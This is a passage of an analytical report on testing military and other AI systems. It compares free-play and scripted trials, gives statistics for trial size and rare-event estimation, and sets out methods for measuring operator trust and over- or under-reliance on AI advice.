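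All of this evidence concerns defects, cases where a program fails to do what its manual or its users require. An unintended use may involve no defect, as when a crew hunts with a threat detector that works as designed. Testers who write cases from a manual are unlikely to cover a use it doesn't mention. Free play should therefore compare better with scripted tests at finding unintended uses than it did at finding defects in a text editor, though none of these experiments tested this.

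### Trials that found nothing

The published stories show that people who are free to experiment sometimes find important things, but not how often. Suppose testers run 100 free-play trials and ten of them turn up something striking. If only those ten are published, readers see the same record as if testers had run ten trials and all had succeeded. A commander who has to give up a month of range time would want to know whether the success rate is closer to 10% or 100%.

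A discovery may also become famous for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Marines giggling under a cardboard box make a better anecdote than forty mechanics who spend a month using a diagnostic tool exactly as the manual describes, but the mechanics' month is also evidence.

Armed forces have good reason to hide an unintended use that an enemy could exploit, and a weaker reason to hide one that embarrasses them. Some of the most serious discoveries may therefore be missing from the record along with the failures. Missing failures make free use look more productive than it is, while missing discoveries make it look less productive, so readers can't correct for both by giving less weight to the stories that remain.

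Shapira and colleagues set a better example than most by describing, besides the eleven failures, five cases in which the agents largely behaved correctly. For instance, agents refused to forge the sender of an email or alter stored records. Eleven out of sixteen is not a failure rate, because the team reports only some of its unsuccessful attempts to make the agents fail.

Anecdotes are enough for some decisions. Shapira and colleagues point out that a single concrete counterexample proves that a vulnerability exists. But to argue that free play deserves money that would otherwise go to scripted tests, its supporters need to know how many free-play trials found nothing and what a scripted test of the same system would have found. The Squad X story doesn't include either piece of information.

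The first gap would be easy to close. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they start, so that disappointing results can't go unreported. Test organisations could do the same with free-play trials, recording the system, the number of operators, the hours and the freedom allowed, then adding the result later, even if it was "nothing new". Where the details are secret, a defence department could still publish the totals. After thirty or forty entries, planners would have a rough idea of what a trial usually finds.

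### A quicker head-to-head study

Closing the second gap requires testing the same systems with both free use and scripted tests. The comparison proposed earlier would do this, but the two teams would have to seal their predictions and wait for a year of service. The software experiments suggest a quicker version, in which the researchers plant the weaknesses themselves.

Researchers could start with an assistant that summarises maintenance reports and give it about ten properties that are harmless in its intended use but harmful in another. For example, its summaries might leave out dates. An engineer looking for recurring faults would hardly notice, but a mechanic who used the summaries to decide when an aircraft was due for inspection would get the timing wrong. The testers and operators would not know which properties the researchers had planted, and a supervisor would separately check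 any work on real aircraft.

Three teams would then get equal hours. One would write and run a scripted test. Another would observe ordinary mechanics using the assistant in their normal work. The third would ask people to break the assistant. The last two teams need to be separate because the most striking discoveries in Squad X, the medical pilot and the live agent trial came from people who were trying to beat a system. The CDAO recommends trials with people who are only trying to do their jobs, and it is unknown how many of those discoveries such trials would have produced.

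The hours counted for each team must include preparation. Free testing performed as well as prepared cases when the experimenters left out the time spent writing the cases, and outperformed them by more than four to one when they included that time in the session. The researchers should also report what each team would cost over several versions of the assistant, because only the scripted team produces tests that others can rerun.

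Judges would count distinct weaknesses rather than reports, and would focus on those that only one team found. The text-editor replication had eight of these, which was too few. If observing the mechanics uncovered three such weaknesses for every one that only the script uncovered, the researchers would need about 30 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. One assistant with ten planted weaknesses has too few, so they would need to repeat the study on at least half a dozen systems, and probably more.

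A scripted team might do well on planted weaknesses only because its members think like the people who planted them. Judges should therefore keep a separate count of unintended uses that nobody planted, and have people from outside all three teams decide which are serious. If the scripted team matched the mechanics on the planted weaknesses but found almost none of the others, testers would have good grounds for paying for free play.

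## How long a trial must run and how many operators it needs

The Marines were trying to beat DARPA's sensor, and they did so within a day. The CDAO advises giving ordinary operators plenty of time, which makes sense only if they seldom invent a use on the first day. To plan a trial, testers need some idea of when new uses appear and how many operators they must watch to see one.

### When people invent new uses

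According to *Local Assimilation of an Enterprise System*, which reviews research on company software, employees are often overwhelmed by the complexity of a new information system and may even worry about breaking something. Most eventually become so competent that they use it without much thought. People are probably most inventive between these stages, when they know the system well enough to play with it but haven't yet formed habits.

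Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, found that users in three manufacturing and service organisations explored and modified a new technology during a fairly brief window after it arrived. Then use became routine, and unsolved problems often became part of how people worked. In a companion article for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, they write that effort and attention fell dramatically after the first few months of use. Later changes came in bursts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. Tyre and Orlikowski (1996), in *The episodic process of learning by using*, report the same pattern for a variety of process technologies, with short episodes of intensive adaptation between longer periods of routine use.

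*Technology adaptation* (Majchrzak, Rice and colleagues, 2000) describes one later burst, in a design team whose members came from several organisations and shared a collaboration tool. The study followed them over a ten-month project. At first they changed how the team and its surroundings worked but left the tool alone. A series of events then made them reconsider and change their arrangements again, which a trial that stopped after the first round of changes would have missed.

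Orlikowski reached a somewhat different conclusion in another study. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, people kept adapting, and at any given time they were doing many things that nobody had anticipated in earlier periods. Orlikowski thought the details probably depended on the firm, but expected people elsewhere to keep adapting too.

These studies support the claim about the first day only indirectly, because none of them counts inventions day by day, and most of the changes they cover in technology and working habits are not unintended uses. They do suggest that a one-day trial would observe operators when they are most cautious, and that testers would see fewer and fewer inventions in a trial that ran for half a year. A trial of three or four weeks falls well inside the productive period, so the decline is a poor reason to shorten it.

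Once operators have settled into a routine, testers could try to start a new burst instead of waiting for one. They could take away the sensor that helicopter crews normally use to find vehicles, or give the crews an unfamiliar mission. Testers should mark each disruption in the logs, because a use that appears only after one may be rare in ordinary service.

### The chance of seeing a use at least once

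Suppose that each operator who has learned the system has a small chance, r, of producing a particular unintended use in any hour. The chance that one operator-hour passes without it is 1 − r. Over H independent operator-hours, the chance of not seeing it is (1 − r)ᴴ, which is very close to exp(−rH) when r is small. If n operators each spend T hours with the system, and the first d hours go on learning it, then H = n(T − d). The chance of seeing the use at least once is

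1 − exp(−n r (T − d)).

If a use appears once in 500 hours (r = 0.002) and the system takes 20 hours to learn, 12 operators working for 40 hours each provide 240 useful hours and a 38% chance of seeing the use. Tripling the number of operators to 36 raises the chance to 76%, while tripling the time to 120 hours each raises it to 91%. Both larger trials take 1,440 operator-hours, but the group of 36 spends 720 of them learning the system and the group of 12 spends only 240.

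Nobody knows r in advance, so testers should set it to the rate of the rarest use they want a good chance of catching. For a 90% chance, they need about 2.3/r useful hours, or 1,150 in this example. A use ten times rarer needs ten times as many hours.

The result also depends heavily on how long operators take to learn the system. If they take 35 hours instead of 20, the 36 operators have only five useful hours each, and their chance of producing the use falls to 30%, while the 12 operators on the long trial still have an 87% chance. If units learn the system during a burn-in period at their home bases, all 40 hours on the range are useful, and the 36 operators have a 94% chance.

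### When only a few operators are inventive

Some operators are more inventive than others, but the formula doesn't account for this. By the formula, the best plan is to give a single operator all 1,440 hours, which would raise the chance to 94%. In practice this would be unwise, because that operator might never stray from the manual.

Suppose instead that only a share q of operators would ever produce the use, and that they do so at the higher rate r/q, so that the average over all operators stays the same. The chance of seeing the use becomes

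1 − [1 − q(1 − exp(−r(T − d)/q))]ⁿ.

The table compares three trials that each use 1,440 operator-hours, again with r = 0.002 and 20 hours of learning. In the last two rows, operators are again equally inventive, but their inventiveness fades after the learning period, as Tyre and Orlikowski's work would suggest.

| Assumption | 36 operators, 40 hours | 24 operators, 60 hours | 12 operators, 120 hours |
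|---|---|---|---|
| All equally inventive, steady rate | 76% | 85% | 91% |
| One in ten inventive | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| One in twenty inventive | 63% | 62% | 45% |
| Rate halves every 150 hours | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Rate halves every 35 hours | 70% | 73% | 65% |

If one operator in twenty is inventive, a group of 12 has a 54% chance of containing none of them, and in that case running the trial longer won't help. Fading matters less unless it is very quick. A decline over several months is closer to the 150-hour row than to the 35-hour one, and in the 150-hour row the long trial still does best. The main risk with a small group is therefore that it lacks inventive operators. The trial with 24 operators for 60 hours is a sensible choice when testers don't know which row applies, since it is never the worst of the three and never far behind the best.

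Testers could also look for inventive operators by asking squadrons who tends to find shortcuts. This would make the trial more likely to uncover an unintended use, but its results would overstate how often ordinary crews find one.

### The five-user rule

Designers of websites and office software often test with only five people. The rule draws on a curve that Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer published in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993). If each user has a chance λ of running into any given problem, then i users will on average find a share 1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ of the problems. Nielsen and Landauer's average for λ was about 0.31, so five users should find

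1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%.

Critics soon found exceptions. Jared Spool and Will Schroeder reported in 2001 that the first five users of some shopping websites found only 35% of the problems. Laura Faulkner, in *Beyond the Five-User Assumption* (2003), drew random groups of five from 60 users. The groups found about 85% of the problems on average, but one found only 55%.

An average λ can also mislead because some problems are much easier to run into than others. Suppose that half the problems affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, so the average is 31%. Five users would find 99% of the common problems but only 10% of the rare ones. That is 54% overall, compared with 84% if every problem affected 31% of users.

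Unintended uses are more like the rare problems, so the five-user rule, which works reasonably well for finding a confusing button, is not a guide to the size of a free-play trial. In the earlier example, an operator who spends 20 useful hours with the system has about a 4% chance of producing the unintended use. Five such operators would have an 18% chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 47 for an 85% chance.

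### What an uneventful trial proves

Suppose that the 12 operators finish their 120 hours each and nobody misuses the system. They have worked 1,200 hours after familiarisation without an event. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with this, testers look for the rate at which an uneventful trial would happen only 5% of the time:

exp(−1,200r) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/1,200 = 0.0025 per hour.

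At the 95% upper bound of 0.0025 misuses per hour, 1,000 operators who each use the system for 1,000 hours a year would produce 2,500 misuses a year. The true number may be zero, but the trial can't rule out one that high. To show with the same confidence that there would be fewer than ten a year, testers would need 300,000 hours without a misuse. That is far more than any trial can provide, so for rare misuses they have to rely on controls in the design and on monitoring after release.

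Even the figure of 2,500 is too optimistic if misuse is a habit of particular people. The trial then contains 12 independent observations, one for each operator, rather than 1,200. If none of the 12 picks up the habit, the 95% upper bound on the share of operators who would do so in a similar period is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%.

In a force of 1,000, that would be about 220 people. With 36 operators, the bound falls to 8%. A trial meant to reassure commanders that a bad habit is uncommon therefore gains more from adding operators than from adding hours, provided each operator stays long enough to form the habit.

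### Estimating what remains to be found

Most free-play trials will record some odd behaviour, and the pattern of what has already turned up helps to estimate how much is still missing. Suppose that testers log 60 episodes in which operators use a system outside its manual, and sort them into kinds. Twelve of the episodes are one-offs, meaning that nothing else of their kind appears in the log. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind is the number of one-offs divided by the number of episodes:

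12 / 60 = 20%.

If we compare each of the 60 logged episodes with the other 59, only the 12 one-offs would have been a surprise. If the next episode is like those already logged, it should have about a 12 in 60 chance of being a surprise.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method from their wartime work on the Enigma codes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. He treats each path that an input takes through the software as a species, and uses ecologists' formulas for estimating how many species in a forest they have yet to find.

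In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was below one in a million. The time since the last discovery was a misleading guide to this chance. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found nothing new for 18 minutes, but at 24 hours, when it was close to exhausting what it could find, it had found a new path 31 seconds earlier. Testers rely on the same misleading guide when they end a trial because the past week was quiet, or extend it because somebody did something odd yesterday.

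Free-play trials produce far less data. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is less than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. With 60 episodes, the typical error could be up to 13 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 30% rather than 20%. Testers would need 400 episodes to lower that limit to 5 points.

The log can also give a rough idea of how many kinds of use nobody has seen. Böhme uses a formula by the statistician Anne Chao, based on the number of kinds seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂). If six kinds appear twice in the example, the estimate is

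(59/60) × f₁² / (2f₂) = (59/60) × 12² / (2 × 6) ≈ 12 unseen kinds.

Ecologists treat this figure as a lower bound, because a sample contains little trace of extremely rare species.

One episode of a use is hardly enough to judge whether it is dangerous. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing reasoning in machine learning to count situations with too few examples as well as those with none. In the trial, the chance that the next episode is of a kind seen exactly once is about 2f₂/n, or another 20%. So about 40% of future episodes would be of kinds testers had seen once or never.

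Böhme also derives a safety guarantee from the estimate. If no input has exposed an error, every error must lie among the unseen paths, so the chance that the next input exposes one can't exceed the chance that it takes a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the same bound. A bound of one in a million is reassuring, but a 20% limit on the chance that the next odd episode will be dangerous would give a commander little comfort. The zero-event calculation gives a tighter limit, about 3/60 = 5%. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether a trial is still producing new kinds of behaviour.

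People have to judge which episodes are of the same kind, whereas a computer can record which path an input took. If testers count aiming at a barn and aiming at a tractor as separate uses, they will have more uses that appear only once and a higher estimate. They should therefore write the sorting rules before they see the log, and have two people sort it independently.

### When the assumptions fail

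All these calculations treat operator-hours or episodes as independent, but those from the same crew are not. A crew that discovers a trick will probably use it several more times that day, and each repetition makes the trick look familiar even though nobody had seen it before that day.

Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) show in *Next-token functional estimation* that more data may not fix this. In one of their simulations, each observation tended to resemble the one before it, and the error of the Good-Turing estimate stayed about the same as the sequence grew. When the method removes an observation, its near-copies remain in the log and make it look less surprising than it was.

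Their remedy is to remove the next few observations along with each one. Suppose three of the tricks in the 60-episode log each appeared four times in a row and never again, while the other repeated uses were spread across the trial. The ordinary method counts no appearance of these three tricks as a surprise. If testers remove each episode together with the next three, the first appearance of each of the three tricks counts as a surprise, and the estimate rises from 12/60 (20%) to 15/60 (25%).

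The correction works when episodes further apart in time resemble each other less and the process as a whole stays stable. It doesn't account for a trick that spreads through a squadron and becomes everyone's habit. Testers can limit that problem by keeping groups of crews apart and counting how many groups discover the trick independently.

The assumption that rates stay steady is also doubtful. The fuzzer in Böhme's example concentrates on inputs close to those that led to earlier discoveries. After ten minutes it had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. Operators may behave similarly, because a crew that learns that the detector reacts to lorries will start to wonder what else it reacts to. An estimate made just before such a discovery will be much too low. Ecologists usually extrapolate only to about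 twice the size of their sample. By that rule, testers could use a two-week trial to predict the next two weeks but not the next year.

The system may change as well. If the developer updates the software halfway through the 1,200 useful hours, only 600 of them apply to the new version, and the upper bound doubles from 2,500 misuses a year to 5,000. Testers can count the earlier hours if they have good reason to think the update doesn't affect the use in question, which is easier to argue for a new map display than for a new language model. Where possible, testers should freeze the software during the trial and run a shorter trial after each major update.

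Finally, the estimates apply only to what the trial could have revealed. Böhme makes this point about fuzzers, which can't generate every possible input, and compares them with a net that misses species smaller than its mesh. If all the flights take place by day, a Good-Turing estimate of 2% means only that crews have almost finished inventing uses for daytime flights on that range.

### Forecasting rare failures of a model

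Developers of language models have a similar problem, since they test a model on thousands of requests before people send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test request by measuring the probability that it will produce a given bad answer. If a model refuses a request 999 times and complies once, an ordinary test would probably record a pass, but measuring the probability would reveal the risk.

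As the number of requests grows, the highest probability among them tends to rise in a regular way. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this relationship is close to a straight line, fit the line to the ten riskiest test requests, and extend it to larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

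Testers can't use this method on crews because a crew remembers what it did on the last flight, whereas a model can receive the same request a thousand times with no memory of the earlier attempts. The forecasts also assume that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, and unintended uses break that assumption. A developer who has tested only requests for summaries can't forecast what will happen when mechanics start asking for inspection dates.

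The two methods could work well together. If a free-play trial showed that mechanics ask about inspection dates, developers could generate thousands of similar requests by computer and use them to forecast how often the model will give a dangerously wrong answer. The mechanics would need to show the developers the new use only a few times.

### Deciding when to stop

Testers should agree on a stopping rule before the trial, for the same reason that monitors should agree on when to withdraw a system. A workable rule might have four parts:

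- No operator's time counts until that person has finished learning the system.
- The trial continues until the useful operator-hours reach 2.3/r for the rarest use that the testers want to catch.
- After that, it ends once the corrected Good-Turing estimate has stayed below an agreed level, such as 10%, for two successive weeks.
- It ends in any case when the budget runs out, and the testers then report the estimate at that point.

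Testers who see a serious misuse should change the plan at once, because they will usually learn more from a controlled follow-up than from another month of free play. A low Good-Turing estimate is no reason to ignore the misuse, since the estimate gives the same weight to a crew that checks its headsets with the alarm as to one that attacks a tractor.

The hardest part is deciding whether another week is worth its cost. In 1994, two professional societies held a three-day symposium on how much testing is enough. Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019) reviewed progress since then in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* and concluded that no single approach could answer the question. They rated progress on statistical methods as substantial but progress on AI and autonomous systems as minimal. The Pentagon still had no standard way to account for the cost of tests, and studies often described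 the benefits without quantifying them. A formula can show that an extra week raises the chance of a discovery from 76% to 85%, but deciding whether that increase is worth the money also requires figures for the costs and benefits.

### Limits on operators and test staff

Most systems get tens of test participants at best, so a trial with 36 operators is a large one. Helmer and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated a way around this shortage of participants. Testing also tends to come late in development, which leaves little time to recruit more people.

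Observers may be just as scarce. Suppose that operators work in crews of three, with one observer for each crew. The trial with 36 operators needs 12 observers for 40 hours, and the one with 12 operators needs four observers for 120 hours. Both take 480 observer-hours, but few test units can spare 12 trained observers in the same week. They could instead bring in a different group of 12 operators each week for three weeks and use the same four observers throughout. The testers could then stop after the second week if the second group finds nothing that the first group didn't.

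Tired or distracted observers also reduce the chance of finding unintended uses. If they recognise only half of those that occur in front of them, the chance of seeing the example use in the long trial falls from 91% to 70%, the same drop as halving the useful hours would cause.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, which reviews test plans and reports on the results, to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. The armed services' own test agencies run the trials, so the order didn't directly reduce the number of observers at them. But a free-play plan takes more judgement to review than a script, which can be checked against a list of requirements, because the reviewer has to decide whether the crews will have enough freedom and time. With half the staff, DOT&E will probably find scripts easier to approve.

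Testers with few operators can combine data from several trials. Wojton and colleagues report that programmes have gained a good deal from pooling data across test phases, especially when estimating reliability, though many don't use this approach fully. Three exercises with 12 operators each could provide nearly as much evidence about a new use as one trial with 36, if all three used the same version of the system and sorted episodes by the same rules. Operators in different units would also be less likely to copy one another's tricks.

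## How trust and reliance are measured when use is optional

A trial could reveal little about reliance when crews have orders to keep the threat detector switched on, even if the trial has enough crews and runs for long enough. The CDAO's April 2024 guidance warns that such orders make reliance hard to evaluate.

### What a free choice reveals

When use is optional, a crew decides whether to switch the detector on, and then whether to act on each alarm. Testers should count these decisions separately. A crew may run the detector on every flight but ignore most of the alarms, or switch it on only over open country but act on every alarm.

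Reliance is harder to measure when the detector is quiet. A crew that flies straight on because it gets no alert is relying on the detector, but the log contains no event to count. Testers have to look for signs that the crew was still searching for launchers itself, such as head movements or the use of other sensors.

If possible, the detector should keep running in the background when a crew switches it off, and record the alarms it would have given. Without that record, testers can't distinguish a crew that sensibly did without a useless device from one that flew past ten launchers. Testers also have to define what counts as one opportunity to use the system. If a crew leaves the detector off for an hour and passes 30 objects, testers could count one refusal or 30. Counting once for each leg of the flight would be a reasonable compromise, as long as testers choose the rule before they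 see the logs.

Operators' choices about whether to use a system don't directly measure their trust in it, even when use is optional. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. A busy pilot may follow an alarm because there is no time to check it, or follow a doubtful one because turning has little downside. A gunner with ten years' experience may leave the detector off without thinking badly of it. Orders and habit probably matter too. Crews may switch the detector on because the squadron commander likes it or because it comes next on the checklist.

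Testers can weaken some of these influences. The commander can tell crews in writing that either choice is acceptable, and testers can leave the detector off the checklist. Testers can vary workload more easily than they can remove it. If crews follow more alarms on missions with heavy radio traffic but rate the detector no higher afterwards, the extra reliance probably comes from workload rather than trust.

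### The pasteuriser experiments

In a 1992 paper in *Ergonomics*, Lee and Moray studied optional use with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave the plant's controllers on automatic or run them by hand. The researchers used regression to identify what made operators' trust rise and fall, and a time-series model to describe how it changed from moment to moment. After studying how operators responded to faults, they suggested that the choice between manual and automatic control depends on operators' trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence that they can run the plant themselves.

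In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports four experiments with the same kind of plant. Operators rated their trust and self-confidence, and Lee compared these ratings with how the operators divided the work between themselves and the machine. The first experiment showed that a fault affected trust over several trials rather than all at once. In the second, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The third produced similar results with different faults, and linked the biases to operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators checked automation more often when they didn't trust it, and certain patterns of checking were associated with poor performance.

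Those percentages are high for a study of human behaviour, and they show that ratings can explain much of optional use. But time-series models usually also draw on a person's earlier behaviour, so part of their success may reflect habit. The operators also ran the same simulated plant repeatedly, while a helicopter crew in free play meets a new situation on every flight.

It seems safe to conclude that testers in free-play trials should ask about self-confidence as well as trust, and should record how recently the system failed. A skilled crew may leave the detector off because it is confident in its own ability, which testers could mistake for distrust of the detector. A false alarm on Tuesday may still affect a crew's trust rating on Thursday.

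Later studies with the pasteuriser disagree about how trust develops, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single study. Muir and Moray (1996) reported that operators' trust developed first from faith, then from dependability, and finally from predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues followed the same procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

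### Questionnaires, logs and interviews

Questionnaires are the easiest measure to collect. The Trust of Automated Systems Test has nine statements about how well people understand a system and how well they think it performs. The Reliance Intentions Scale measures how willing people say they would be to depend on it. Crews could fill in both within a few minutes of landing.

Questionnaires can miss changes in what people do. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw explanations showing which words had influenced the AI. Average trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same with explanations (4.40) as without (4.45). Yet when people had started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, those who saw explanations accepted it 38.9%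 of the time, compared with 29.6% for the others. That difference was borderline statistically significant, but a tester with only the trust scores would have had no reason to look for it.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar split in a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke. Giving people information about an expert system, an early kind of AI that worked from rules, brought their confidence closer to the system's real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a 2008 study of a device that helped people tell friend from foe, however, participants who knew how reliable the device was trusted it more and relied on it more than those who didn't.

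A single trust score can also combine different beliefs. Two crews could both circle 5 out of 7, one because it has watched the detector for a month and the other because it has no alternative. The Pentagon has asked industry for a "comprehensive way to measure user trust in AI-enabled systems", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools*. Its request distinguishes confidence in a system's accuracy from trust that rests on hope that the system will work.

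A trust rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any fact about the detector, so testers can't say whether it is too high. They can instead ask crews a question with a checkable answer, such as "Of the next ten alarms, how many will be real?" With the detector's original settings over quiet country, the right answer is about one, so a crew that says seven is expecting about six too many real alarms.

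Logs record what crews do and require no effort from them. ARLIS recommends collecting data passively within fielded software, partly because this doesn't disturb the operator. A log can record whether a crew followed or overrode an alarm and how long it took. The response time can show that a crew didn't look outside before following the alarm, as when the crew turns within a second.

Checking is useful evidence because people who trust a machine completely have little reason to check it, and Lee's fourth experiment supports this. An eye tracker can show how long a pilot looks at the ground after an alarm. Testers can also give crews a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If crews respond faster with the detector on, they are probably giving less attention to searching for launchers.

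All these signs are ambiguous. A pilot may stare at the display because they doubt it or because they find it useful, and may check an alarm only because an instructor said to. The second task adds to the workload, which may itself increase reliance. Bodily measures are even more ambiguous. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) gives heart rate as an example of an unreliable measure, because it reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

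Interviews can supply the reasons, though people tend to give tidier reasons than they had at the time. Asking the crew about one alarm on the day it happened should produce better answers than asking them at the end of the month what they thought of the detector.

### Three records of the same event

Schoeffer and colleagues note that some researchers treat reliance as a "behavioral trust measure". Testers can distinguish trust from reliance if they link the log, the rating and the interview to the same event. Suppose the detector sounds at 14:32 and the crew turns away within two seconds, without looking outside. At the end of that leg, the pilot says there was a 30% chance that the alarm was real. In the debrief, the pilot explains that an unnecessary turn has almost no downside. A tester with only the log would infer strong trust, and one with only the rating would infer that the crew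 ignored the alarm. With all three records, the tester can see that the crew made a sensible decision to turn even though the pilot doubted the detector.

Monthly averages of trust and reliance wouldn't show whether the alarms a crew follows are the ones it believes. The testers don't need a rating for every alarm, which would annoy the crews and might change how they fly. They could choose one alarm in five at random, wait for a quiet moment to ask for a rating, and give the log entry, the rating and the interview notes the same number so that they can be matched.

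### Calculating over-reliance and under-reliance

If testers know what the AI advised, what the operator did and what the right answer was, they can calculate two rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = correct outputs rejected / all correct outputs

Suppose two crews each make 200 decisions between two options, with advice from an AI that is right 160 times. Crew A follows 144 of the correct outputs and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Crew B follows 128 of the correct outputs and 32 of the wrong ones. Because there are only two options, a crew that rejects a wrong output gets the right answer.

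| Measure | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs followed | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Over-reliance rate | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Under-reliance rate | 16 of 160 (10%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 168 of 200 (84%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

A common rule of thumb is that trust is calibrated when people rely on a system about as often as it is right. Both crews meet this standard, because they rely on the AI 80% of the time and it is right 80% of the time, but crew A gets 32 more decisions right than the other crew.

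Schoeffer and colleagues work out how much the rule leaves open. With these two figures at 80%, a crew could be right in anything from 60% to 100% of its decisions. It would reach 100% by rejecting exactly the 40 wrong outputs, and fall to 60% by rejecting 40 correct ones. Crew B follows the same share of correct and wrong outputs, so it shows no ability to tell them apart. A crew that rejected one output in five by drawing lots would expect to do just as well:

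0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Crew B would have done better to follow the AI every time, which would have made it right in 80% of its decisions. Schemmer and colleagues point out more generally that if an AI's errors are random and nobody can detect them, people should always follow it when it performs better than they do on average, and never when it performs worse. Matching reliance to performance is a mistake in that case. The match is necessary only for a perfect score, because a crew that is right every time follows exactly as many outputs as are correct.

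By the same mathematics, a crew has to follow this AI more than 60% of the time (2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.60) to outperform it. Testers can treat a lower rate as a warning sign, because a crew that follows the AI less than 60% of the time will do worse than the AI alone, no matter which outputs it rejects.

### Finding the cause of a poor score

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This separates the losses caused by following an AI too often or too seldom from those caused by failing to tell one situation from another.

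This comparison gives a different diagnosis of crew B depending on how much its instruments showed. If they contained enough information to spot every error, a rational crew would have followed 80% of the outputs and been right every time. Crew B also followed 80%, but it fell 32 percentage points short because it failed to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the instruments gave no clue, a rational crew would have followed every output and been right 80% of the time. Crew B then fell only 12 points short, entirely because it rejected outputs too often.

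In the first case, the crew needs a better display or more training in recognising errors. In the second, it needs advice to stop second-guessing the AI. These cases show why the Department of Defense wants tests of calibrated trust to inform both the system's developers and the people who plan how the forces will use it. Testers can tell which case applies only if they have recorded what the crew could see.

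All these calculations count every mistake equally, which would be misleading for the threat detector. Over quiet country it gives about 10 true alarms and 99 false ones. A crew that turns away every time has an over-reliance rate of 100%, although it is using the detector as its designers intended. Suppose a needless turn does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real launcher does 1,000. The crew that always turns causes 99 units of harm. If another crew ignores half the false alarms but also one real one, its over-reliance rate falls to about 50%, but the harm rises to about 1,050 units. For systems like this, testers should report the harm from mistakes along with the rates.

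### A running estimate of calibration

Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that estimates how well users' trust matches its trustworthiness while they use it for hiring, financial and legal tasks. It scores the user's trust from 0 to 1, weighting whether the user adopts its answers at about 85% and the user's own ratings at 15%. A second score represents the system's trustworthiness, based on evidence that an observer enters. If the trust score exceeds the trustworthiness score by more than a set amount, the software reports over-trust, displays a warning and sends the language model a prompt meant to correct the problem.

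Ding and colleagues ran 15 sessions with 144 recorded steps. The estimates responded to events as intended, but the trials also revealed design flaws. The estimate of trustworthiness started from the model's score on a general benchmark, not from evidence about the task. The system was supposed to step in sooner when the stakes were higher, but it didn't. It was set to respond to over-trust with explanations, although corrections had narrowed the gap in all six cases where the researchers observed them.

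They conclude that software should judge calibration from the underlying evidence rather than from the difference between two summary numbers. The two crews support that conclusion, because the simplest such difference, the share of outputs followed minus the share that were correct, is zero for both. The chatbot also counts adoption as trust, so a user who accepts an answer because a deadline is near will appear to trust it more. An estimate like this might still be useful in a free-play trial for prompting observers to look more closely.

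### What operators would have decided alone

The over-reliance rate doesn't show whether the AI changed anybody's mind. When crew A followed 16 wrong outputs, it may have abandoned 16 correct answers, or it may have been about to make the same mistakes anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. They count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two measures of appropriate reliance:

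relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against the AI's wrong advice / all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose crew A had written down its first answers. When the AI was right, the crew's first answer was wrong 40 times, and it switched to the AI's answer in 24 of those cases, so its relative AI reliance is 24/40 = 60%. When the AI was wrong, the crew's first answer was right 30 times, and it kept that answer 24 times, so its relative self-reliance is 24/30 = 80%.

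The AI therefore misled the crew only six times. In the other ten cases where the crew followed a wrong output, they had already chosen the same wrong answer. Depending on the crew's first answers, the final log could have been the same if the AI had misled them in all 16 cases or in none. Commanders should look at how the AI presents its advice if it misled the crew, but they may need to improve the crew's own skills if the crew was already wrong.

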